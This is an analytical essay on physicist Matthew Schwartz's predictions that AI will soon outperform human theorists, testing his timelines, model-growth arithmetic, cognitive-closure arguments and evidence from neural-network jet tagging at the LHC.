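# Matthew D. Schwartz's argument that AI may soon outperform human physicists

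## Who Matthew Schwartz is and what he predicts

Matthew D. Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard University, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon surpass humans at theoretical physics and may then develop physics that no human can understand. He first made this argument in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Reviews Physics*, and has since extended it in talks and essays.

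Schwartz works on quantum field theory, which deals with what matter is and how particles interact, and wrote a widely used textbook on it, *Quantum Field Theory and the Standard Model*. He is also a principal investigator at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), one of the US National Science Foundation's AI institutes. Schwartz (2026) recounts in *Vibe physics* that his first paper using modern machine learning, from 2016, was an early use of deep learning in particle physics.

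Schwartz has ties to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It published *Vibe physics* as a guest post on its website on 23 March 2026, when it launched its science blog. A second guest essay, *Claude-shaped science* (2026), followed on 1 October. On the same day he released *BootLoops* (2026), a paper on a toolkit of scientific programs that a language model can operate. He states in the acknowledgments that Anthropic funded the project but does not endorse its results or views. The funding is relevant wherever he reports how well Claude performs. It does less to explain his forecast, which he published more than three years before the first guest essay, with a Google model as his example.

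Theoretical physicists work with mathematics and concepts rather than instruments. A theorist may use known laws to calculate what particles should come out when an electron and a positron collide, or may propose a new law where the known ones fail. Experiments then determine whether the theorist is right. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, says in Chang (2026), *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, the Russian version of a New York Times report, that experiments are needed because a theory can be fully consistent and still not describe nature.

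Schwartz is mostly talking about large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in text, code or equations. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters. Google's PaLM, the model he discussed in 2022, had 540 billion of them. An agent is a model running in a loop. It issues a command that executes a program, takes in the output, and issues the next command, so it can work through a long calculation and keep its notes in files. Schwartz calls the step from chat windows to agents "the real phase transition" in his own work.

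### Four claims

Schwartz makes four claims that are easy to run together, and evidence for one of them does not automatically support another.

Schwartz's mildest claim is that AI makes human physicists faster. In *Vibe physics*, he describes a two-week project in which Claude did the calculations for a paper under his direction. He estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a second-year graduate student, or three to five months alone. He calls the gain tenfold. By his estimates, the project went six to eleven times faster than it would have if he had worked alone, and 26 to 52 times faster than with the student. These figures rest on a single project and on his guesses about how long it would have taken without Claude. At a Harvard panel covered by Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, he called AI "completely transformative to the way that we do science."

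Other theorists now report similar experiences. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), Juan Maldacena, one of the most eminent theorists, says that many colleagues find AI helpful with calculations that used to be too long. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps AI agents running around the clock. Kagan-Kans interviewed Schwartz in October 2026 and describes him as an even more aggressive user. But working faster has not simply meant producing more papers. Schwartz wrote in March that he usually had four or five projects going at once, and that most of the ambitious problems he tried ended in failure.

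A stronger claim is that AI reaches the level of a trained researcher. Schwartz measures this by the stages of an American doctorate. First-year students mostly take courses. Second-year students work on well-defined projects with existing methods and answers their supervisor can check. From the third year on, students choose their own direction, judge which approximations matter, and sometimes discover that they were asking the wrong question. When Schwartz says a model is at the second-year level, he means it can carry out a well-defined project under close supervision.

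Then there is the claim that AI exceeds human intelligence altogether, so that people are no longer the better physicists at any stage.

The last claim is that AI will produce physics that humans cannot understand. In the 2022 comment, Schwartz suggested that machines may come to grasp concepts more powerful than symmetry, one of the main organising ideas of modern physics, and that these "may never be understandable to human beings." This does not follow from machines being smarter, since a smarter machine might still explain its results to people, as a good teacher does. It also does not require machines to be smarter in general, since a machine could exceed human understanding in one narrow area and remain behind elsewhere.

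### The dates

Schwartz has given dates for only some of these claims. Each calendar year in brackets is the date of the statement plus the length of time he predicted.

| Date of statement | Source | Forecast | Claim it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Schwartz, journal comment | Language models reach human scale "within a few years" and move past it by the end of the decade | AI exceeds human intelligence |
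| November 2022 | The same comment | Machines may use concepts that people can never understand; no date | Physics beyond human understanding |
| August 2024 | Public lecture in Aspen | AI amplifies human researchers; no date | Faster physicists |
| March 2026 | Talk at the American Physical Society's summit in Denver | Language models surpass human intelligence in five years (2031) | AI exceeds human intelligence |
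| March 2026 | Schwartz, *Vibe physics* | Ph.D. or postdoc level in about a year (March 2027) | A trained researcher's level |
| March 2026 | The same essay | AI outperforms people in every domain in about ten years (2036) | AI exceeds human intelligence |

The 2022 date refers only to size. Schwartz compared the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in animal brains, and extended the trend. A human-scale model in this sense has about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses, but it may or may not think as well as a person. According to Chua (2026), in the Physics World report *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, Schwartz also used the number of parameters as a stand-in for intelligence in the Denver forecast.

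His date for AI overtaking physicists has also slipped, from the end of the decade to 2031 and then to about 2036. The last two dates became public within three days of each other and probably refer to different standards. Being ahead in every domain is harder than being ahead on some overall measure, so a forecaster could consistently give it five more years. But Schwartz does not draw this distinction himself, and his essay's ten-year prediction that AI will be "truly smarter than all of us" sounds much like what he predicted in Denver for five years out. These dates are safer to read as rough expectations than as the output of a model.

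The forecast for March 2027 is the most testable, because it is close and Schwartz says what it is based on. He places models at the first-year level around August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 could do the coursework for nearly any Harvard course, and at the second-year level by December 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. He gets from there to March 2027 by what he calls "blunt extrapolation." He does not show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. If models advance by one year of graduate school every four months, they would advance by nearly four more years in the fifteen months from December 2025 to March 2027, which would bring them to roughly the end of an American doctorate in physics.

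Schwartz's extrapolation is weak because both of its data points come from the supervised stage of training, and they are little evidence of how fast models will progress beyond it. By his own account, the work changes after the second year from carrying out a project to choosing one. He thinks current models lack the taste for this, meaning a sense of which directions are likely to lead somewhere. He says he does not know how models will make that progress, but suggests that experts may have to train them or that they may train themselves.

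Progress since then has been uneven in this way. Kagan-Kans reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished problems, each from a single prompt and each about a day's work for a leading expert. For well-defined calculation, the March 2027 forecast looks cautious, if anything. But people had already posed these problems, so the test didn't measure whether the model could come up with such problems itself. Schwartz's own toolkit of October 2026 would mostly speed up work physicists already do. It is meant for a model under human supervision, and Schwartz presents it as a way to combine existing knowledge from separate fields, not to push back the deepest boundaries of any one of them.

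### Ten thousand Einsteins

Schwartz also offers a more hopeful picture. The notice for his Aspen lecture, *10,000 Einsteins*, presents AI as a catalyst for human researchers. (The notice adds that AI enhanced the abstract, so the title is better evidence of his thinking than the adjectives are.) In Denver, he said that with AI "we can get 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one." His reasoning assumes that talent for physics follows a bell curve, with most physicists near the middle and an Einstein far out in the right-hand tail. AI assistance moves the whole curve to the right, so many more people meet the same standard for being an Einstein.

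The tail of a bell curve does behave like this, as an example with illustrative numbers (not Schwartz's) shows. If a century produces a million physicists and one is an Einstein, that one lies about 4.75 standard deviations above the average on a normal curve. Ten thousand in a million is one in a hundred, a level about 2.33 standard deviations above the average. To produce ten thousand Einsteins, the curve must therefore move up by about 2.4 standard deviations. The shift would be 3.0 with a hundred thousand physicists and 2.1 with ten million, so the assumed headcount makes no great difference. With a million physicists, the average physicist using AI would perform at a level that fewer than one in a hundred reach without it. That is a large effect, but far smaller than a ten-thousandfold increase in anybody's ability, which is how a listener might take the slogan.

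The example assumes that AI improves every physicist by the same amount. If AI mostly helps weaker physicists catch up, the curve narrows as it shifts, and the upper tail grows much less. The example also assumes that the supply of great physics is limited by talent. Ten thousand brilliant theorists could produce many consistent theories, but without new measurements they would have no way to tell which one is true.

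Schwartz's predictions are also in tension with each other. His ten thousand Einsteins are humans assisted by AI, so the humans must contribute something. If machines surpass human intelligence in five years, it is hard to see what humans would contribute for the other ninety-five years of the century. One of his Denver slides, shown in a photograph accompanying Chua's report, reads "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." The two ideas can be put in sequence, with assisted humans first and machines working alone afterwards. But ten thousand a century is a hundred a year, so on his own dates the assisted period would produce between 500 and 1,000 Einsteins.

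### What he expects to remain for people

Schwartz advises students who want a scientific career to look at experimental work. He points out in *Vibe physics* that Claude cannot find out by computing alone what is actually in a human cell, or whether the San Andreas fault is growing, because these things have to be measured. Much of the measuring is awkward manual labour, such as reaching blindly into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a steel flange by feel, or moving a laser a fraction of a millimetre to align it. He considers a robotic hand that could do this extremely difficult and expensive to build. He expects AI to direct the human experimenters, whom he compares to the trained dogs that rescue teams still send into collapsed buildings.

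Schwartz can imagine theoretical physics becoming like music theory or French literature, a discipline for people who enjoy a certain way of thinking. On this view, people would still do theoretical physics, but the world would no longer depend on them for new results. He finds it ironic that the humanities may be all that is left after thirty years in which science and engineering displaced them.

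APS News (2026) reports that in Denver Schwartz named taste as a key scientific skill for the future, which gives theorists another advantage in the nearer term. They may not keep it for long, since he said at the same session that AI may learn to ask good questions within a decade. He expects manual skill to remain useful for longer, with experiments relying on human labour "for the foreseeable future." That is hard to reconcile with his prediction that machines will outperform people in every domain by about 2036, unless he means only intellectual domains or human labour stays cheaper than robots.

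## Machine growth and the limits of the human mind

Schwartz gives two main reasons for his forecasts. Machines are growing very quickly while people are not, and some physics may lie beyond the limits of the human mind. If the growth argument works, machines will become better physicists than people. The argument from limits is about whether people could understand what the machines find.

Schwartz has not set out the growth argument formally, but it comes down to three premises:

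1. Machine capacity grows about tenfold a year.
2. Human capacity is fixed on any timescale that matters.
3. Ability at physics rises with capacity.

If all three are true, machines overtake people and keep going.

### The arithmetic of 2022

In his 2022 comment, Schwartz estimates that the human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, a cat's 10 trillion and a honeybee's about 1 billion. The human count is about 185 times PaLM's 540 billion parameters. At tenfold growth a year, models would close that gap in log₁₀(185), or about 2.3 years. PaLM came out in April 2022, so their parameter count would match the human synapse count in mid-2024.

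Tenfold a year was a fair description of growth up to that point. In the slides for a later talk, *Machine Learning and the Future of Particle Physics*, Schwartz (2023) starts his list of models with Google's BERT, which had 94 million parameters in 2018. PaLM, four years later, had 5,700 times as many, an increase of nearly ninefold a year.

Schwartz says that the human brain took 10 million years to triple in size. He puts the difference between the growth rates of machines and brains at "a factor of a million," but his figures give a ratio of about 21 million. Tenfold growth a year for machines is a rate of ln 10, or 2.3 per year, and the brain's rate is ln 3 divided by 10 million, or 0.00000011 per year. In his 2023 slides, biological intelligence instead doubles every million years, which lowers the ratio to 3.3 million.

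The discrepancy does not affect his conclusion. At either rate, the brain would grow by less than 0.01 percent in a century, so he can treat it as constant. The date when machines overtake it then depends only on how far behind they start and how fast they grow.

### Dyson's timescale

Schwartz sets this race against a much longer history, which he takes from the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, asked whether life could survive forever in an expanding universe. He noted that evolution takes about 10⁶ years to produce a new species, 10⁷ for a genus, 10⁸ for a class and 10⁹ for a phylum, and that it took less than 10¹⁰ years to get from primeval slime to humans. (Schwartz misquotes him slightly, giving 10⁸ years for a genus.)

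Schwartz extends Dyson's series of evolutionary timescales. After 10¹¹ years biologists would need a rank above kingdom, after 10¹² years another above that, and after 10²⁰ years the distinction between humans and protozoa would be "a rounding error." Dyson concluded that nobody can set a limit to the physical forms life may take, though he suggested that within another ten billion years it might inhabit a sentient computer.

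On this scale, it is hard to believe that human intelligence is the highest possible, but that doesn't tell us whether anything will exceed it soon. Taxonomic ranks reflect how far lineages have diverged, so a new class of animals could easily be less intelligent than the old ones. Dyson's figures better support the premise that human capacity is fixed. If a new species takes a million years to evolve, natural selection will not give physicists better brains this century.

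### Model size since 2022

A parameter normally stays the same once training ends, whereas a synapse changes in strength with use, and its effect depends on the timing of the signals that reach it. There is no agreed number of parameters equivalent to one synapse. If machines grew tenfold a year, this would hardly matter, because even a ratio of a thousand parameters to one synapse would add only three years to the time they need to match the brain. But growth has been much slower, so the ratio matters a great deal.

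In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) reports that OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 within two years, and then to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 after almost three more years. In 2023 the trend reversed. Erdil estimates from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. Researchers had found that, for a given amount of computation, developers should train smaller models on more text. Smaller models also cost less to run, which mattered more once millions of people were using them.

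Model sizes have since grown again, but slowly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open model, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It is about five times the size of PaLM, which came out four years earlier, so growth was roughly 1.5-fold a year. Tenfold growth each year would have produced a model more than 3,000 times larger than Kimi K3. Companies keep the size of most closed models secret, so there may be bigger ones. Elon Musk says that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, which would still be only 6% of Schwartz's figure for the brain. The market research firm Omdia estimates that the largest models have grown by just 5% a year since 2021, according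 to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*.

Schwartz has not adjusted his argument to this. In Denver in March 2026, he still measured machines by their parameters and said they were "still growing by roughly 10 times each year," Chua reports. In his 2023 slides, he gave GPT-4 170 trillion parameters, nearly a hundred times Erdil's estimate, and on that basis dated the crossing to 2023. OpenAI did not disclose the number, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Erdil's figure puts GPT-4 between a mouse and a cat on Schwartz's scale.

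### Does size measure ability?

The reversal would defeat the argument if ability depended on size alone. Schwartz wrote in 2022 that "size isn't everything," although he was referring to energy use. Training PaLM took around a million kilowatt-hours. He estimated that a person needs about 16 years and 10,000 kilowatt-hours to learn to solve the same problems as Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific text. That made the person a hundred times more energy-efficient. He expected machines to become more efficient and to generate their own training data, as the Go program AlphaGo had done.

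The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of ability, which can be used to compare models of different sizes. Within the same family, larger models score higher. Meta's four LLaMA models of February 2023 range from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and their scores rise steadily from 96 to 110, or about 14 points for each tenfold increase in size. This pattern does not hold across generations. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145 with 35 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of Erdil's estimate for GPT-4.

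Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year. That is about as much as a LLaMA model would have gained from a tenfold increase in size, though models have not grown nearly that fast. The comparison is rough, because increases in size raised scores less in some later families. Still, it suggests that Schwartz was wrong about the growth in model size but much closer to right about how fast models would improve.

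Schwartz's comparison with animals fails in a similar way. Kimi K3 has fewer parameters than a cat has synapses, yet it can write software. Counting connections is evidently a bad way to compare machines with brains, but correcting the error strengthens his conclusion, because machines can do intellectual work with far fewer than 100 trillion parameters.

### Compute and task length

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is a better candidate for the quantity that grows. It has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Developers have also learned to get more out of each calculation. In another set of slides, *Theoretical High-Energy Physics and Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz (2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone double this efficiency every 6 to 14 months. If that still holds, the two effects together produce 9-fold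 to 20-fold growth a year. This is probably the best way to defend his tenfold figure.

A more direct measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to Globaia, which uses data from the evaluation organisation METR up to April 2026, the length of tasks on which AI succeeds half the time has doubled every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. The table shows how long each quantity would take to grow 185-fold, the gap that Schwartz started from.

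| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to grow 185-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, as Schwartz extrapolated | 10-fold | 2.3 |
| Parameters, from PaLM to Kimi K3 | 1.5-fold | 13 |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 3.2 |
| Length of task completed | 7-fold | 2.7 |

Schwartz's premise about machine growth still holds if growth is measured by compute or task length instead of parameters. But he then loses the human threshold that the number of synapses in a brain provided. Epoch AI's index has no score at which a model becomes a better physicist than a person.

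In 2024, Schwartz compared the number of operations a brain performs in a lifetime with the number used to train a language model. He assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and multiplied by a lifetime of 100 years to get 10²² operations, a thousand times fewer than the 10²⁵ he gave for training. But a century has about 3 billion seconds, so the answer should be 3 × 10²⁵, about three times the training figure. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 16 lifetimes on Schwartz's assumption about the brain. Yet by his own account the best models were still at the level of a second-year graduate student that December, so training with more operations than a brain performs in a lifetime did not make a model a better physicist than people. Either the brain performs more operations than he assumed or people learn more from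 each one.

Task length is measured in human working time, so it needs no conversion between brains and machines. Its weakness is that the tasks are mostly in software and have scorable results. Extending the trend to physics assumes that research consists of longer tasks of the same sort, which is doubtful for choosing a research question.

As a fallback, Schwartz argues in his 2023 slides that "even subexponential growth will soon exceed human capacity," and writes that he finds it impossible to believe that AI has reached its endpoint. He is right that steady growth at any rate eventually passes a fixed level, but "soon" depends on the rate. Starting from Kimi K3's size, parameter counts would reach 100 trillion in about nine years if they grew 1.5-fold a year, and in more than seventy at Omdia's 5%. If growth levels off first, they may never reach that number. The parameter trend broke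 within months of his comment, which is a reason for caution about extending any of the other trends by a decade.

### Cats and chess

Schwartz's second reason, which does not depend on growth rates, is that the human mind has limits that computers do not. He points out that people can hold only five to nine concepts in working memory at once, and that they like equations short enough to write on one line. They also like to visualise data, so they project it onto two dimensions, even though eyes, he says, "have nothing to do with particle physics!"

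He then asks whether a cat could ever learn to play chess. If people are not qualitatively different from cats, he argues, they must have limits too, and a theory of everything, which would cover all the forces and particles of nature, may be beyond them. He thinks the slow progress of particle physics may be a sign of this, since its problems may be "just too hard (for us)." At the present rate, he says, a complete theory might take 100 years or 10,000.

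Philosophers call this position cognitive closure. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), defined a type of mind as closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to understand that theory. Monkeys may grasp things that are closed to rats, and humans may grasp things that are closed to monkeys, but McGinn saw no reason why the series should end with a mind that is open to everything. His example was consciousness, however, and he suggested in a footnote that the more arcane parts of cosmology and quantum theory might lie just within human reach. He also thought that a long history of failure was "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive," which also applies to Schwartz's evidence from particle physics. Physicists may be stuck because their experiments cannot reach the energies at which the rival theories differ, in which case a better brain would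 be stuck too.

The astronomer Martin Rees holds a view closer to Schwartz's. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes him suggesting that people may be as unaware of some concepts crucial to physics as a monkey is of Darwinism.

### Tools for thinking

The physicist David Deutsch replied to Rees in the book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. Deutsch argues that if the supposed limit on the human mind is one of speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If the limit is of some other kind, he says, the claim amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

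The first half of the dilemma is strong against Schwartz, because the limits he lists are mostly of this kind. Paper and computers make up for a small working memory and let people work through long equations. The inability to picture four dimensions is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. People can count the parts of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, even though nobody can visualise one. Each corner has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

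Schwartz lists Feynman diagrams, the sketches physicists use to organise calculations of particle interactions, among the notations that help people think. His 2024 slides describe a calculation for five particles in which these diagrams produce an expression of 79 terms, too long for people to take in. A neural network that he and his colleagues trained reduced it to a single term that people can read at a glance.

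The other half of Deutsch's dilemma is much weaker. McGinn believes that consciousness has an entirely natural explanation which humans happen to be unable to grasp. That is no more supernatural than a cat's inability to grasp chess. One commenter on the forum post also questions whether tools provide understanding at all. Someone with enough paper could follow the rules of an enormous calculation and have no idea what the result meant.

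In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book by McGinn, Dennett (1991) attacks the comparison with animals. A monkey cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it cannot understand the question either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit." Dennett asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer. Schwartz's cat is not an example, because it has never wondered how to play chess. Physicists can at least say what they want from a theory of everything. Schwartz mentions calculating the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism and which physicists can so far only measure. This makes their position look better than the cat's, though they could still be asking the wrong questions.

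Schwartz wrote in 2022 that a child and a Nobel laureate have identical cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales. He meant that the gap between them is tiny compared with the gap between people and future machines. But the laureate understands quantum field theory and the child does not, so much of that understanding must come from something other than innate capacity. Deutsch similarly attributes differences between people, brain damage aside, to software rather than hardware in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

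The growth argument treats human capacity as fixed, which is true only of a brain with no help. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors see that human brains evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects, and conclude that people will never understand curved spacetime. The brain has hardly changed since, but people worked out the theory with mathematics, instruments and one another's help. If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get gradually harder rather than stop suddenly.

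### What each side would have to show

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand." Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from being able to grasp it. People could have a theory that predicts every measurement correctly and still be unable to make sense of it. If a machine discovered such a theory, the two sides could agree on every fact about the case and still describe it differently. Schwartz could say that physics had passed beyond human understanding, while Boudry and colleagues, who already count computer models of the climate as extensions of the mind, could say that people had used a tool to represent another part of nature.

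Boudry and colleagues ask believers in closure to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people any closer to a solution. Nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can survey tools that do not exist yet. It would be fairer to ask Schwartz for a specific theory, found by a machine and confirmed by experiment, that able physicists still cannot follow after years of trying with the best notation and AI tutors available. He would also need some reason to think that the obstacle is the human mind rather than a poor explanation.

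Schwartz's opponents have to show that people could understand a theory discovered by a machine, not just use it. They point out that strange ideas have become teachable before, but people discovered those ideas, so the ideas were bound to be ones that people could grasp. The same may not be true of a law with millions of terms and no shorter form, which a computer could store and apply without anyone seeing why it holds. The opponents need an example of a theory that a machine found first, that baffled the experts, and that graduate students later learned to use and explain without the machine's help.

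## High-dimensional data and physics that people may not understand

Schwartz's idea that machines may surpass human understanding draws on his field, particle physics, where neural networks already outperform the methods that he and other physicists designed by hand.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides about a billion protons a second. One collision can produce hundreds of particles, each with its own energy, direction and other measured properties. This data is high-dimensional, meaning that many numbers describe each collision. In *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics*, Schwartz (2021) counts roughly 1,000 dimensions for the particles and 100 million for the detector's electronic readings.

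Nobody can picture a space that large, so physicists traditionally reduce the data to a few observables, single quantities with a physical meaning. To find the Higgs boson, for example, they calculated a single mass from the energies and momenta of four particles. Collisions that produced a Higgs boson clustered at 125 GeV, where there were very few other collisions. But only about one Higgs boson in ten thousand is this easy to see.

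### Two ways to find a top quark

The top quark, the heaviest known quark, decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, a carrier of the weak nuclear force. The W boson often decays into two lighter quarks. Each of the three quarks becomes a spray of particles, and if the top quark was moving fast enough, the sprays merge into one narrow jet. Lighter quarks and gluons make similar jets, which can outnumber the top jets by 10,000 to one.

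The traditional way to pick out top jets, a task called tagging, relies on knowledge of how the top quark decays. A physicist splits the jet into smaller sprays and checks that there are three. Their combined mass should be near the top quark's 173 GeV, and two of them should have a combined mass near the W boson's 80 GeV. Schwartz helped devise one such method in 2008.

The machine-learning approach starts with simulated jets, whose origin is known. A neural network takes in the momenta of the particles in each jet, up to 600 numbers, and returns a score. Training adjusts the network's parameters until top jets score high and the others low, without any explicit information about W bosons.

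Schwartz compares the methods by how much they would improve a search. If a sample holds S top jets and B background jets, chance fluctuations in the background are about √B, so S/√B measures how clearly the signal stands out. A tagger that keeps a fraction ε_S of the top jets and ε_B of the background multiplies this ratio by ε_S/√ε_B. In his 2024 slides, Schwartz lists factors of 2.6 and 3.4 for two traditional methods and 11.2 and 12.3 for two neural networks. He notes there that the networks provide "less physical insight."

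The networks have improved since. *OmniX* (Hallin, Kasieczka and Rose, 2026) compares recent ones on a standard set of simulated jets. The best, OmniLearned-L, keeps 30% of the top jets while letting through one background jet in 3,486, which gives a score of 0.3 × √3,486, or 17.7. If background fluctuations were the only source of error, a search using the better traditional method would need about 27 times as much data to do as well.

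### What the observables leave out

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand why an AI system gives its answers. Physicists often pursue it by trying to recover familiar observables from a trained network. In his 2022 comment, Schwartz argues that this misses the point because the network always does better than the observables extracted from it, and this "marginal enhancement" is the key to its power. He expects the gap to widen. If he is right, explaining the network in human terms leaves out what makes it better.

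A month later, Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, reported something close to a test of this claim. They began with three basic observables, including the mass of the most likely W boson in the jet. An algorithm then added others one at a time from 7,320 candidates, all formulas built from the particles' energies and the angles between them. After nine additions, the results stopped improving. The table compares a small network using these twelve observables with the alternatives.

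| Method | Background jets for each one let through, keeping 30% of top jets | Schwartz's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Better traditional method (Schwartz's slides) | not given | 3.4 |
| Twelve observables (Das and colleagues) | 1,249 | 10.6 |
| Particle Transformer network (Das and colleagues) | 1,602 | 12.0 |
| PELICAN network (Das and colleagues) | 2,289 | 14.4 |
| OmniLearned-L network (Hallin and colleagues) | 3,486 | 17.7 |

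Schwartz is right that the observables perform worse than the networks, but they achieve about two-thirds of PELICAN's improvement over the traditional method and half of OmniLearned-L's. The gap has widened as he predicted, although the observables were chosen in 2022 and the network they are compared with trained on about a billion additional jets. For some tasks there is hardly any gap. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025), for example, describes a formula that almost matches a network at telling quark jets from gluon jets.

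The gap also cannot widen forever. The simulation determines the probability of any jet x if it came from a top quark, p(x | top), and if it came from the background, p(x | background). No tagger can do better than one that ranks jets by the ratio p(x | top) / p(x | background). Current networks may be getting close to this limit. All the networks that Hallin and colleagues compare classify 94.4% or 94.5% of jets correctly, although the largest has about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. They differ more in how much background they reject.

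Researchers have also started to study how the networks work internally. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small Particle Transformer to find top jets, then disabled or swapped its components to see which ones mattered. The network's internal signals matched observables for two-pronged jets better than those for three-pronged jets, even though a top jet has three prongs. Rai and Ganguly infer that the network had learned on its own to detect the W boson, much as physicists do.

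They also report that six of the network's sixteen attention heads, the units that relate particles to one another, recover 97.3% of its performance. Performance here is measured by AUC, the probability that a random top jet scores higher than a random background jet. Good taggers have very similar AUCs. The highest in the comparison by Das and colleagues is 0.987, and 97.3% of that is 0.960, which is lower than the AUC of any tagger they list. The six heads could therefore leave out most of the surplus that Schwartz cares about.

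A more serious problem for Schwartz is that some of the networks' advantage may come from learning the quirks of a simulator rather than from a deeper understanding of nature. The networks train on simulations, and Schwartz himself warned in 2021 that these were not built to reproduce every subtle correlation a network might exploit. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) reports a related effect in the taggers that the ATLAS experiment uses to identify the type of quark behind a jet. As these taggers improved, the difference between their performance on simulated and real data grew.

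### Symmetry, the lion and the bat

Schwartz applies the same reasoning to the concepts of physics. Electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity, so in his view symmetry matters mainly because it makes the laws simpler for people. Notation such as Feynman diagrams is a similar aid. Schwartz sees no reason to expect a machine's internal notation to resemble ours, or symmetry to matter as much to a machine as it does to us.

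Results from top taggers suggest that symmetry helps machines too. PELICAN has the symmetry of special relativity built into its design. With 45,000 parameters, it rejects more background than the Particle Transformer does with 2.14 million. Schwartz could reply that people built in the symmetry, and that a machine with enough data might manage without it.

Schwartz also suggests that machines may perceive the world as differently from us as a lion or a bat does. He takes the lion from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that if a lion could talk, we would not understand him, and the bat from Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be one. But Nagel's question was about experience. People cannot know how echolocation feels to a bat, yet they understand how it works well enough to build sonar. Physicists want the machine's theory, and they could have that without knowing what the machine experiences,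 or whether it has any experience at all.

### Does understanding have to be shareable?

Schwartz's comment was partly a response to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), by Krenn, Pollice and colleagues. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, and say that scientists would still want to understand how it did so. Following the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, they hold that scientists understand a theory when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. They say a machine has understood something if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. They propose a test in which a machine teaches a human student and a referee questions both. The machine passes if the referee cannot distinguish the quality of its explanations from that of the student's.

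Schwartz could accept all of this, because it leaves open whether a machine that fails to teach anyone might still understand its subject. He rejects Krenn and colleagues' further claim that a machine which truly understands something will always be able to explain it, however far the subject is beyond what experts know. He likens this to the saying, often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you do not understand a concept unless you can explain it to a child. He replies that the gap between a machine and a physicist may be far wider than the one between a physicist and a child. Krenn and colleagues offer their claim as a belief and do little to defend it. Schwartz's reply shows only that it could be false.

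Schwartz used to be more hopeful. In the 2021 review, he listed three possible outcomes: physicists might interpret the machines along traditional lines, the physics might be beyond human intelligence, or people might develop a new language for it. He thought the last was the most promising, and wrote that he saw "no limit to our capacity to compartmentalize, simplify, and extrapolate." Twenty months later he wrote that all we can ever do is reduce the machine's understanding to our language.

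Krenn has moved closer to Schwartz's forecast but does not share his attitude. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt in which Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, but thinks that tools, perhaps AI-based themselves, could break the solutions into manageable chunks. The excerpt also describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles. The players got better at the puzzles, so people can learn at least some of what a machine has learned without a verbal explanation, but it is hard to tell how fully the players understood the concepts.

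Anna Golubeva (2022), in *On interpretability in AI*, objects to Schwartz's position that interpretability is neither achievable nor needed. She knew him through IAIFI and wrote her reply in its internal chat. Schwartz asks why we should expect machines to explain things to us, and she answers, "Because we build these machines." They are tools, and engineers can design them to communicate. This is a good reason to try, but it does not guarantee success, because people design a network's training and do not choose what each parameter will do.

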